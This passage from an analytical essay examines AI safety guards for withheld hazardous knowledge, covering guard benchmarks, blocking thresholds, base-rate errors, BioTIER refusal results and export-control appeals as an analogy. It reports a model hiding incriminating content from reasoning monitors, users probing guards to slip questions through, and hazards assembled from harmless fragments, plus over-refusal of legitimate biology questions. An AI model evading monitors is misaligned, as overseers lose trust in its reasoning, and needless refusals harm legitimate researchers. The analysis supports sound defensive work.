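The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In one of OpenAI's tests, the guard had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. Both versions of the guard did better than GPT-5 Thinking, a much more capable general model. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user messages, they did marginally worse. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a guard that reasons from the policy. Few developers will have that option for withheld knowledge, because tens of thousands of realistic, correctly labeled attempts to obtain a detector process would be hard to collect and dangerous to keep.

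A guard given a policy with forty detailed entries may apply the wrong one. *RePolicy* (2026), which concerns guards for AI agents, proposes a two-step solution. The guard first receives only a short description of each policy's scope and selects the policy that applies. It then receives the full text and writes a rationale and a label. For the camera, the short description could be the controlled outcome in the published entry, and the full text could include the experts' confidential notes, which would enter the guard's context only when it selects that entry. *RePolicy* also scores the selection separately from the final judgement, so the developer can tell whether a mistake came from choosing the wrong rule or from misapplying the right one.

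Some guards combine the two approaches. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one with a built-in taxonomy of harms that operators can adapt, so that each decision depends on the active rules. Its training data include cases in which changing the policy changes the correct label, which should make the guard less likely to ignore those rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) can be used to test for this. It contains 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies about fictional concepts, so a model can't pass by relying on what it learned in training about danger. The model has to name every rule that a conversation violates, and it gets no credit for only labeling the conversation unsafe.

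A policy-attributed label names the rule behind a verdict. HaloGuard gives one with every verdict, drawn from 46 written policies, but those policies shaped its training data and a developer can't change them by editing a prompt. When a refusal is disputed, "detector entry" is far more useful than "unsafe" because the reviewer knows which text to open. The label doesn't identify what the answer would have contributed, so the guard also needs to give the one-sentence reason.

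HaloGuard's training method would need to change before it could help with withheld knowledge. HaloGuard pairs each kind of harmful prompt with a harmless twin that has the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent, which teaches a guard not to react to words alone. A guard for the detector entry should also ignore a reassuring purpose, so its twins should keep the intent the same and change the content. For example, a student could ask why a detector sits in a vacuum in one prompt and how a factory makes the seal last for years in the other.

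### Reasoning at run time or only in training

Reasoning takes time because the guard has to produce it word by word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured the delay for ARBITER, a guard that argues first that the content is safe, then that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two arguments. On 500 prompts, ARBITER averaged 0.664 seconds per example, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard that gave only a label. The paper also cites earlier work in which free reasoning added 170.7% to the response time and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%.

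Two-thirds of a second is a short wait for one person and a large bill for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches, even though a fast classifier screens the content first in subjects such as biology. The saving from screening is easy to estimate. If a quick check takes 0.067 seconds and sends 2% of messages to a reasoner that takes 0.664 seconds, the average is

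0.067 + 0.02 × 0.664 ≈ 0.080 seconds,

about an eighth of what it would cost to reason about everything. Only the flagged 2% of messages have to wait for the reasoner.

A guard can also learn from written reasoning but output only labels. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way. They had a larger model annotate about 812,000 examples with an intent, a risk category, a safety label and the reasoning that connects them. The finished guard outputs only the three labels. Its average F1 on 17 tests of questions and answers was 0.878, compared with 0.858 for the strongest ordinary guard tested and 0.845 for an 8-billion-parameter guard built around written reasoning.

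The details are less flattering to reasoning than the headline. After a first round of training, the results depended on which examples included the reasoning:

| Examples with written reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.856 |
| All | 0.828 |
| Half, chosen without regard to difficulty | 0.840 |
| All borderline cases and half of the rest | 0.860 |

Training the guard with reasoning on every example made it worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the guard learning to depend on reasoning that it could no longer write when it was in use. Even the best mixture of examples with and without reasoning scored only 0.004 above training with no reasoning. Most of the later gain came from finding examples that the guard got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and training it to prefer its correct attempts. All the main results were measured with reasoning switched off, so they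 don't show how much the same guard would improve if it reasoned at run time.

DT-Guard would be a poor choice for the detector entry without changes, because it starts from the user's intent and its nine risk categories are fixed in training. It is a better model for the first tier, where a fast guard must recognise borderline cases and send them on. It is still unclear whether a guard could apply the missing-link test without writing out its reasoning. The *ImplicitHop* experiments are somewhat encouraging, since large models followed short chains of supplied facts this way.

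Latent reasoning is a compromise in which the guard works through intermediate steps as internal numbers and never turns them into words. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a guard called CoLaGuard that learns from written rationales at first and later compresses them into such steps. LR-Guard, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), does the same with ARBITER as its teacher, and can also reconstruct an explanation if someone asks for one. Its speed relative to ARBITER depends on how much it has to write:

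| Output | One example at a time | Fifty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 133 times as fast | 23 times as fast |
| Decision and a short structured record | 19 times | 11 times |
| Reconstructed reasoning as well | 3.5 times | 4.6 times |

This would let a developer use latent reasoning for every flagged message and generate an explanation only when a user disputes the result. But a reconstructed explanation may not describe how the guard reached its decision.

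### Whether the stated reasons match the decision

A reviewer who handles a complaint relies on the guard's stated reason. If the guard wrote "the answer names a match that no published source gives", the reviewer will look for a published source. That work is wasted if the guard reacted to the word "detector" and wrote the reason afterwards.

Most tests of guards don't check for this. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for policies that users write themselves, measures whether the guard reaches the right verdict and names the right rule, but acknowledges that it doesn't independently verify the guard's explanations. A guard could therefore do well on both measures while giving false reasons.

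*ConsisGuard* (2026) sets a higher standard for reasons. A well-grounded rationale identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the rule, and connects the rule to the input. A rationale that is generic or cites an irrelevant rule is only weakly grounded. For example, "This concerns sensitive imaging technology" would not meet the standard, but "The reply would match the second coating to a baking schedule, which the detector entry covers as a process step" would. A guard could still write the second rationale after deciding on other grounds, so good grounding makes a reason checkable but doesn't guarantee that the guard based its decision on it.

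There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The clearest evasion came in tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and a guard has no such instruction. The result is still a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of how a guard built on a similar model reached its verdict.

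A developer can test whether the guard's stated reason affects its decision by changing the fact that the reason depends on. In the coating example, the guard's reason is that no published source gives the match. The developer adds a page from a standard textbook that does give it, changes nothing else and runs the guard again. If the label changes to "allowed", the stated reason probably did affect the decision. If the guard still blocks the answer and writes a new justification, something else was responsible. The developer can check the other tests the same way, by changing the listed outcome or replacing the decisive setting with the design of the housing seal, then seeing whether the label changes accordingly. Each trial takes only one more run of the guard, so a developer could do this for a sample of refusals every day and for every refusal that a user disputes.

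The guard's full reasoning should go to reviewers, not users. OpenAI gave outside testers the safety reasoner's written reasoning and live feedback on the classifiers' labels, and reported that this let the testers search for weaknesses far more systematically than they could have with ordinary access. A user with the same information could revise a question until the guard allowed it, and could learn from the reasoning which step the guard treated as decisive.

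## Setting the threshold and measuring the errors

It is seldom certain that an answer would supply withheld knowledge. In the coating question from the failed batch, for example, the experts' note could be out of date. The developer therefore has to decide how likely a hazard must be before the guard blocks an answer, then measure how often the guard blocks safe answers and how often it allows hazardous ones.

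### The blocking rule

Let p be the probability that an answer would supply withheld knowledge. A wrong block has a cost, C_fp, such as the time a fire instructor loses. A miss has a cost, C_fn, such as the harm done when a smuggler gets closer to a working detector. If the guard blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, because the block is a mistake only when the question is legitimate. If the guard allows the answer, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

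p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp,

and solving for p gives the rule:

block if p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1%, and if a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

Nobody can measure exactly how much harm each kind of error does. The harm from a miss is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what else the user can get. If another company's model gives the same answer freely, one more copy does little extra harm. Writing down a ratio of the two harms for each list entry still helps, because people can then argue about a number. It also shows the flaw in Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument numerically, since treating the harm from a miss as unlimited gives a threshold of zero.

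The threshold also depends on what happens when the guard blocks a question. Suppose refusing a legitimate user does 10 units of harm, sending them to a weaker model does 2, and missing a hazardous question does 990. The threshold is then 1% for a refusal but only about 0.2% for a fallback to the weaker model. The developer can therefore divert some questions that it couldn't justify refusing, provided the weaker model lacks the withheld knowledge.

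The rule assumes that the guard's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in every 100 questions it scores at 2% are hazardous. When a reasoning guard writes "90% likely", the figure may have little to do with how often it is right, so the developer has to check the scores against labelled cases and correct them. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of hazardous questions than real traffic does, so a guard calibrated on such a set will overestimate the hazard in use.

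### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose users ask a model a million questions, of which 100 seek withheld knowledge. A guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the hazardous questions, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. A flagged question therefore has less than a 1% chance of being hazardous.

A slower second stage can examine only the flagged questions. If it keeps 95% of the true hits and 5% of the wrong flags, the totals change like this:

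| | Hazardous questions caught | Hazardous questions missed | Legitimate questions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both stages | About 90 | About 10 | About 500 | 15% |

With the first stage alone, the guard blocks about 105 legitimate questions for each hazardous one it catches. Using it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a wrong block. With both stages, the figure falls to between five and six.

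The second stage releases nearly five hazardous questions that the first stage had caught, but it also releases about 9,500 legitimate ones, or 2,000 for each additional miss. A developer who considers a miss more than 2,000 times as bad as a wrong block should therefore leave out the second stage and block everything the first one flags.

This problem doesn't show up in most published tests because hazardous cases make up a large part of them. On a test with 500 hazardous and 500 legitimate questions, the same first stage would catch 475 hazardous questions and wrongly flag 5 legitimate ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. The first stage's F1, the measure that HaloGuard and DT-Guard report, would be 0.97 on this test but 0.02 on the million questions.

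Rarity also makes misses much harder to study than wrong flags. If reviewers read 200 of the first stage's flags at random, they will find about 198 legitimate questions and can look for what triggered the guard. The five misses are among almost 990,000 unflagged questions, and a random sample of 10,000 of those has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Developers therefore measure recall on collections of known hazards, so the result depends heavily on who chose the cases.

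### BioTIER and its three tiers

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a test that measures both kinds of error in biology. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The test has 542 prompts in three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance, the narrowest and most dangerous topics | 249 | Refuse all ordinary users, including verified scientists |
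| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse the public but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology, harmless or close to the boundary | 144 | Answer everyone |

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Experts then reviewed them in three rounds, and a prompt entered the test only if they reached a consensus. This rule guarantees agreement on the final set, but it doesn't show how often the experts disagreed during review. Prompts that divide experts are probably also hard for a guard to classify, so if the team left out many of them, the test is easier than real traffic near the boundary. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers involve subjective judgement and that some edge cases may remain.

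The team gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, without tools or any earlier conversation. If a developer's filter blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information the prompt asked for. The three agreed on whether the model had answered in about 96% of the replies they graded, but this figure doesn't measure how much the experts agreed about what is dangerous.

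A safe completion, which gives general information instead of what the user asked for, counts as a refusal. It therefore earns as much credit as a flat refusal on a dangerous prompt and loses as much on a benign one.

Refusal rates on the first two tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its wrong refusals clustered close to the boundary, where the team had deliberately placed 10 of the 24 benign themes. Marshall and colleagues see this as a sign that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary, not toward biology in general. That is a fair reading, but these refusals still obstruct researchers whose whole field lies near the boundary.

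A good average can also hide poor performance on one topic. One theme, which the team keeps anonymous for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A guard could catch 95% of hazardous questions overall and still miss almost all of those about detectors, so a developer should measure recall separately for each list entry.

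The results are also relevant to how much harm a miss does. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 prompts marked for refusal, and only 10 were consistently refused by all 52 models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strictest safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are free to download. But BioTIER doesn't check whether an answer is correct or useful. A weak model's wrong answer can't replace a strong model's right one, so a miss by the strong model may still do serious harm.

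### How quickly the scores change

Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models in May and repeated the test on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and the same grading:

| Model | Prompts refused in May | Prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

None of the four changed by more than about two percentage points on the benign prompts. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, compared with none in May. Google had evidently added or tightened a safeguard, and the improvement hardly reduced how often Gemini answered benign prompts on this test.

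SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (12 November 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusals of dangerous prompts stayed near 99%. Over roughly a month, Grok 4.7's refusals of dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, and it answered slightly more benign prompts. SecureBio traced both models' changes to blocks by outside filters. A model's launch score can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the developer never retrains the model.

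### Why OpenAI's figures don't compare

OpenAI has published several figures for its biology safeguards, and they appear to contradict one another. SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, against 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the GPT-5.6 monitor, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% on biology, measured on the company's own test set. A separate test covers the model's own behaviour without the monitor:

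| What the test covers | Who chose the cases | Dangerous cases handled correctly | Benign cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards | SecureBio | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards | SecureBio | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| The GPT-5.6 monitor | OpenAI | 94.8% | No figure alongside it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitor | OpenAI | 94.3% of severe cases, 91.1% of dual-use cases | 98.9% |

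The first and last rows probably differ because the two organisations define danger differently, not because Sol is safer without its safeguards than with them. SecureBio marks all 149 dual-use prompts as ones a model should refuse when ordinary users ask, while OpenAI blocks the responses that its own taxonomy rates as high risk. If OpenAI allows a question that SecureBio would refuse, the answer counts as a failure on BioTIER but doesn't count against the monitor's recall.

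The cases also come from different sources. OpenAI's set for the monitor mixes borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI hadn't seen in use. Subject experts checked them. This is a sensible test of whether the monitor catches what OpenAI is worried about, but it is weaker evidence about hazards nobody at OpenAI has thought of. The company describes the set as challenging, so recall on easier cases could be higher. The 94.8% recall is also incomplete evidence without a false-positive rate on comparable traffic, since a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

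The monitor's figures do contain a useful warning about layers of defence. Its check on prompts caught 87.7% of the cases and its check on answers caught 89.7%, so they missed 12.3% and 10.3%. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, both would miss only

0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 1.3%

of the cases. The actual overall miss rate was 5.2%, four times as high, so if the overall figure counts a catch by either check, the two tend to miss the same cases. A developer can't multiply the error rates of several guards to predict how well they will work together, and has to test the whole system.

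Comparing Sol with Astra is safer because both were given the same test. Astra clearly refused more of what SecureBio wants refused. The effect on benign users is less certain. Wrong refusals rose from about 1% to 4.7%, but with only 144 benign prompts, that means from one or two prompts to about seven. The timing also differed. SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards after a limited release, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, whereas Astra's score comes from a configuration that OpenAI provided for testing. Gemini's score can move 28 points within weeks, so either Sol or Astra may behave differently today.

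These rates also shouldn't be applied to all traffic, because BioTIER's benign prompts are all about biology and many are close to the boundary, while most people ask about something else. In the million-question example, moving from Sol's rates to Astra's would catch about 17 more hazardous questions and wrongly block about 37,000 more legitimate ones, but the second number would be much lower in real traffic.

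### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to accept many wrong flags at first, and its classifier triggered the fallback on almost all biology questions. The company had found that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

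Anthropic judged that missing a hazardous question could be catastrophic, and an unnecessary fallback to the weaker model is a fairly minor mistake. Both are reasons to set a low threshold for blocking. But the blocking rule applies to one question at a time, and a biologist who gets the weaker model on every question suffers that small loss hundreds of times.

Researchers were already unhappy about refusals before Fable. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who in May 2026 described using frontier AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration". Fable's filters added to the complaints. Anthropic says it knew the launch settings would frustrate legitimate users. The filters also blocked questions from students, doctors, and people trying to understand their symptoms or test results.

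Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that, in testing, the update had cut biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless.

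The 85% figure is useful for estimating how often users will see a fallback, but it gives almost no information about misses. In the million-question example, the first stage flags 10,094 questions, 95 of them hazardous. An 85% cut removes about 8,580 flags. If these are all wrong flags, the guard still catches 95 hazardous questions, but if they are 8,485 wrong flags and all 95 true hits, it catches none. The total number of flags is the same either way, because true hits are such a small part of it.

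Anthropic checked for this and says the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99% of the time or 80%. A developer can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, which also lets more hazards through, or by improving the classifier's ability to tell harmless questions from hazardous ones. Anthropic describes its update as an improvement of this second kind, which is plausible given the new rules and training data. Comparing recall on the same hazardous cases before and after the update would show whether that description is right.

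SecureBio's November results are encouraging because Opus 5.5 answered many more benign prompts while its refusals barely changed. Anthropic had released that model with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable. The results can't supply the missing figure for August, since they concern a different model and a later change. Such safeguards also remained strict, as Opus 5.5 still failed to answer more than 40% of the benign prompts after the improvement.

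### Capping the burden on legitimate users

If people can't agree on how harmful a miss is, a developer can instead limit how often the guard may interfere with legitimate questions. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tests this approach on biology assistants. The method tries thresholds in steps of 0.05 and chooses the lowest (strictest) one that keeps interference with legitimate questions within a limit of 20%. Interference includes warnings and deletions as well as refusals. To allow for chance, the method compares the limit with an upper confidence bound on the interference rate instead of the observed rate. If no threshold meets the limit, the method classifies the task as infeasible.

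That can happen before the developer's own guard has done anything. Many companies build products on another company's model, which may refuse a question before their guard sees a draft answer. For each question, let P be 1 if the model's provider intervenes and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be the same for the guard that comes afterwards. The user experiences

I = P + (1 − P) × D.

The added guard can only increase I. Claude Opus 4.8's provider-level refusals already affected 33.1% of the legitimate questions in one of Mahato's tests, so no threshold on a later guard could have met the 20% limit. The corresponding rate for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini was zero.

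The same accounting can be used to measure how much each component contributes. Mahato defines selectivity as the share of dual-use questions that meet some interference minus the share of matched benign questions that do. Of the six combinations of model and guard tested, two passed, and both used Opus. Opus's own refusals contributed 55.3 percentage points of selectivity. One of the added guards contributed nothing, and the other reduced selectivity by 4.3 points. A company that looked only at the final result could have paid for a guard that made its product slightly less selective.

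Mahato then tested the two successful combinations on 104 new pairs of questions, each containing one the model should answer and one it should refuse. Both still interfered more often with the questions it should refuse. But the upper bounds on interference with the benign questions were 51.8% and 40.9%, far above the limit. The actual rates could be lower, and a benign question paired with a dangerous one is probably harder than average. Even so, the results are a warning that a guard can distinguish the two groups and still interfere often with honest users' questions.

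Mahato also tested whether automated graders from three model families could reliably judge what remains in an answer after a guard has edited it. None met the standards set in advance, so the study does not claim that the guards removed hazardous content. The same caution applies to general-level answers about the camera. If a model deletes an oven temperature but says it matches the one in a well-known public process, the answer still reveals the temperature.

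### Hazards assembled from fragments

None of these tests shows how well a guard catches a hazard assembled from harmless pieces. BioTIER's prompts are single questions, and each dangerous one is dangerous by itself. Marshall and colleagues plan to include longer conversations. Mahato's matched pairs are also separate questions. OpenAI's test set for the GPT-5.6 monitor includes whole conversations, but OpenAI didn't publish separate recall for those in which the pieces were dangerous only in combination.

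OpenAI also tests Astra against automated attackers that adapt over several turns. It scores whether the model's responses could meaningfully help with a harmful request, which helps identify a model that can be pushed into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. Someone collecting fragments doesn't need to overcome a refusal, because every reply can be one the model would give a student.

LatchBio's benchmark comes somewhat closer. According to Marshall and colleagues, 46 of its tasks require an AI agent to notice a hazard hidden in what looks like ordinary research. But the agent receives each task as a whole, whereas a guard may have to connect questions asked months apart.

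A useless guard can still have high accuracy when questions are scored individually. Suppose ten users each ask five questions about making a detector, and only the fifth answer completes the withheld process. A guard that allows all fifty answers is correct on forty of them, an accuracy of 80%, but all ten users obtain the process. A test for fragments therefore has to count the users who reach the listed outcome.

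For the camera, experts could write series of questions whose answers together reveal which baking schedule goes with which coating. They could pair each series with a nearly identical one about a match found in any textbook. A good guard would stop the first series before the decisive answer and let the second run to the end. The experts could then spread the same questions over several weeks or accounts to see when the guard fails to connect them. This test would be expensive because only people who know the process can write it, and the developer would have to protect the questions as carefully as the experts' notes.

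## Settling disputes over a classification

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a guard will block some legitimate questions, and the people who asked them may have expertise that the guard lacks. A camera technician, for example, may be certain that a repair has nothing to do with making detectors. Exporters face the same problem when it is unclear whether an export control list covers their product, and they can ask the US government for a ruling. Auditors and judges have found many faults in how officials make these rulings, and AI developers can learn from those faults.

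### Asking whether an item is military

In a commodity jurisdiction request, a company asks the State Department whether its product, service or technical data belongs on the munitions list. A company can also use the procedure to ask State to reconsider an item already on the list, under section 120.4 of the ITAR (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Commodity jurisdiction*). State must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item.

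Suppose a company has toughened a firefighter's camera for use on police vehicles and can't tell whether the new version counts as military. Section 120.12, in the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, sets out what happens:

1. The company submits Form DS-4076 electronically. It doesn't have to register with State first.
2. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, and in some cases other agencies and industry.
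3. The directorate considers the camera's form and fit, its function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use.
4. The company gets a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If it has no final answer after 45 days, it can ask in writing for faster handling.
5. If the company disagrees with the answer, it can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who must reply in writing within 30 days. It can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, for whom the rule sets no deadline.

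The 45-day limit is weaker than it looks, because passing it gives the company only the right to ask State to hurry.

Glynn (2024), in *Commodity Jurisdiction*, advises exporters on the form. A manufacturer or an exporter may apply, but an exporter that didn't make the product needs a letter of authorisation from the manufacturer. The application should explain whether the designers had a civilian or military purpose, who paid for the early development and whether any parts began as military ones. If it contains too little information, the directorate returns it without a decision. A false statement can be a crime. Glynn advises the company to treat the camera as if the ITAR cover it until the answer arrives.

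### Commerce's rulings and disputes between departments

If the company knows that its camera falls under the EAR but not which entry applies, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a commodity classification. The bureau studies the technical specifications and replies with an entry number or EAR99. For a broader question, such as how the bureau interprets a rule, the company can request an advisory opinion, which gives guidance but doesn't commit the bureau to granting a licence. Neither reply settles whether the camera is military, which only the State Department can decide.

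Departments also disagree about whether to grant particular licences. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, gives the reviewing departments 30 days to make a recommendation on an application, and treats a department that doesn't reply as having no objection. If they disagree, the dispute can rise through four levels:

| Level | Who takes part | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
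| Operating Committee | Officials from the reviewing departments | The chair, from Commerce, decides after hearing the others |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote |
| President | The President | Final decision |

A department that objects to a decision has five days to appeal it to the next level. Exporters can't use this appeal process and have to wait while the departments argue. The government is supposed to decide each application or refer it to the President within 90 days, according to a letter to the bureau's leadership on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website.

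### How well the procedures work

The most detailed audit is old. *Export Controls* (2002), by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, examined both kinds of ruling.

Commerce completed 12,457 classification requests in fiscal years 1998 to 2001 and sent only 40 to State and Defense for a second opinion. The departments agreed that 9 of those 40 belonged to Commerce and 12 to State. Another 18 needed a full jurisdiction request, and the company withdrew the remaining one. Commerce picked the 40 because they looked doubtful, so the rest were probably safer on average. But GAO found 253 more that appeared to meet Commerce's criteria for a second opinion. In two cases involving night-vision technology, Defense objected to Commerce's control of the items only when the companies later applied for export licences. Since most Commerce items don't need a licence,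 other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Commerce denied that it had misclassified anything.

The State Department was supposed to settle jurisdiction requests within 95 days. It took longer on 62% of the 802 requests it decided between October 1997 and May 2001, and its median time was 118 days. When the Defense and Commerce Departments both made recommendations, they disagreed 35% of the time, and State took a median of 51 extra days when they did. It put one request about night-vision technology on hold until officials finished reviewing how the munitions list should treat that technology.

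The delays were expensive because State's stricter rules generally applied in the meantime. One company couldn't compete for a large contract in China while it waited more than a year for State to decide that the item fell under Commerce's jurisdiction. State reached the same conclusion in 36% of its cases, so the stricter interim rules were unnecessary for those applicants.

More recent figures cover the number of requests and the wait for a decision better than the outcomes. In March 2026, the State Department estimated that it would receive 300 jurisdiction requests, each taking the applicant about four hours to prepare. During the period GAO studied, the department decided about 220 a year. Glynn puts the typical wait at 45 to 55 business days, or nine to eleven weeks. That suggests an improvement on the old median, though it is one lawyer's estimate.

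The trend for licences has been worse. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, taking an average of 38 days and approving 85% of them. In calendar 2025 it processed about 30,500, taking an average of 62 days. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* describes this as expeditious because 62 days is well below 90. The letter on the Senate Banking Committee website cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely.

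Both accounts could be accurate. The bureau's average covers only the applications it processed, so an application left unprocessed all year doesn't raise it. If a developer publishes only the average time its reviewers take to close an appeal, it can improve the figure by leaving the hardest appeals open. The developer should also publish how many appeals are still open and how long the oldest has waited.

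Staffing is probably part of the explanation. In 2025, GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had not planned staffing across the whole organisation since 2016.

### A ruling without published reasons

Courts provide only a limited check on these decisions. The Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR, bars judges from reviewing the government's designation of an item as military "in regulations". In 2009 a federal appeals court had to decide whether that bar covered a ruling that officials had never published.

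Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The munitions list covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications" but didn't name the model he tried to export. At the trial, an official testified that the State Department's directorate had concluded that the model met the description. He wouldn't say what the specifications were or why the directorate had concluded this, and the prosecution didn't produce the decision. The judge told the jury to treat the matter as settled. The jury convicted Pulungan, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

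In *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, Easterbrook (2009) wrote the opinion reversing the conviction. He held that the bar on review covers only what the regulations contain. If the list had named the riflescope, nobody could have challenged the designation in court. Since the list gave only a description, the government had to prove that the riflescope fitted it. He compared the directorate's claim to "secret law" and objected to a designation that officials kept in a desk drawer, "taken out only for use at a criminal trial".

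However, Pulungan won on a narrower point: the government had conceded that it must prove he knew he needed a licence, and it couldn't. He had lied to his associates about where the riflescopes were going, but apparently because he believed in an embargo on Indonesia that had ended two years earlier. The manufacturer had known about the directorate's ruling since 2003, but Pulungan was an outsider to the industry and had no way to look it up. Because the court could reverse on that ground alone, its criticism of unpublished reasons carries less weight as precedent than its language suggests. *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly That Particular Riflescope Was Manufactured to Military* (2009), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concluded that the case may have opened the door "a crack" to court review of unpublished rulings.

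Easterbrook suggested two remedies that would suit a guard. The directorate could keep its general description and add "including but not limited to" followed by the models it had already tested, which would warn exporters without narrowing the rule. If the reasons really are secret, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets courts resolve disputes over them without unnecessary public disclosure. Neither side had tried this. Pulungan demanded a fully public trial of the question, and the prosecutor demanded total secrecy.

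### The appeals panel for government secrets

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel reviews decisions to keep information secret. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House. Anyone who has asked an agency to declassify a document can appeal to the panel if the agency gives a final refusal or misses its deadline. Officials who hold secret information can also appeal if they think it shouldn't be secret.

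The panel often disagrees with the agencies:

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The earlier figures come from a presentation by the panel, ISCAP (2019), and the latest from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supports the panel. The rates for single years swing widely because the panel decides so few appeals. In fiscal 2024 it ruled on 14 while about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace the waiting cases would take more than 80 years, although the panel also closed 44 that year without a ruling. Six documents "released in part" accounted for 258 of the 436 pages reviewed, and the figures don't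 show how much of those pages the public can now read.

Appealed documents are not typical of all classified documents, so the results of appeals don't show that agencies are wrong about three-quarters of their secrets. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals, of which three researchers had filed 820 (69%). They and most of the other appellants study history, so they ask about old documents, whose secrets have had decades to lose their importance. Journalists seldom use the procedure because it takes too long. People also tend to appeal when they expect to win.

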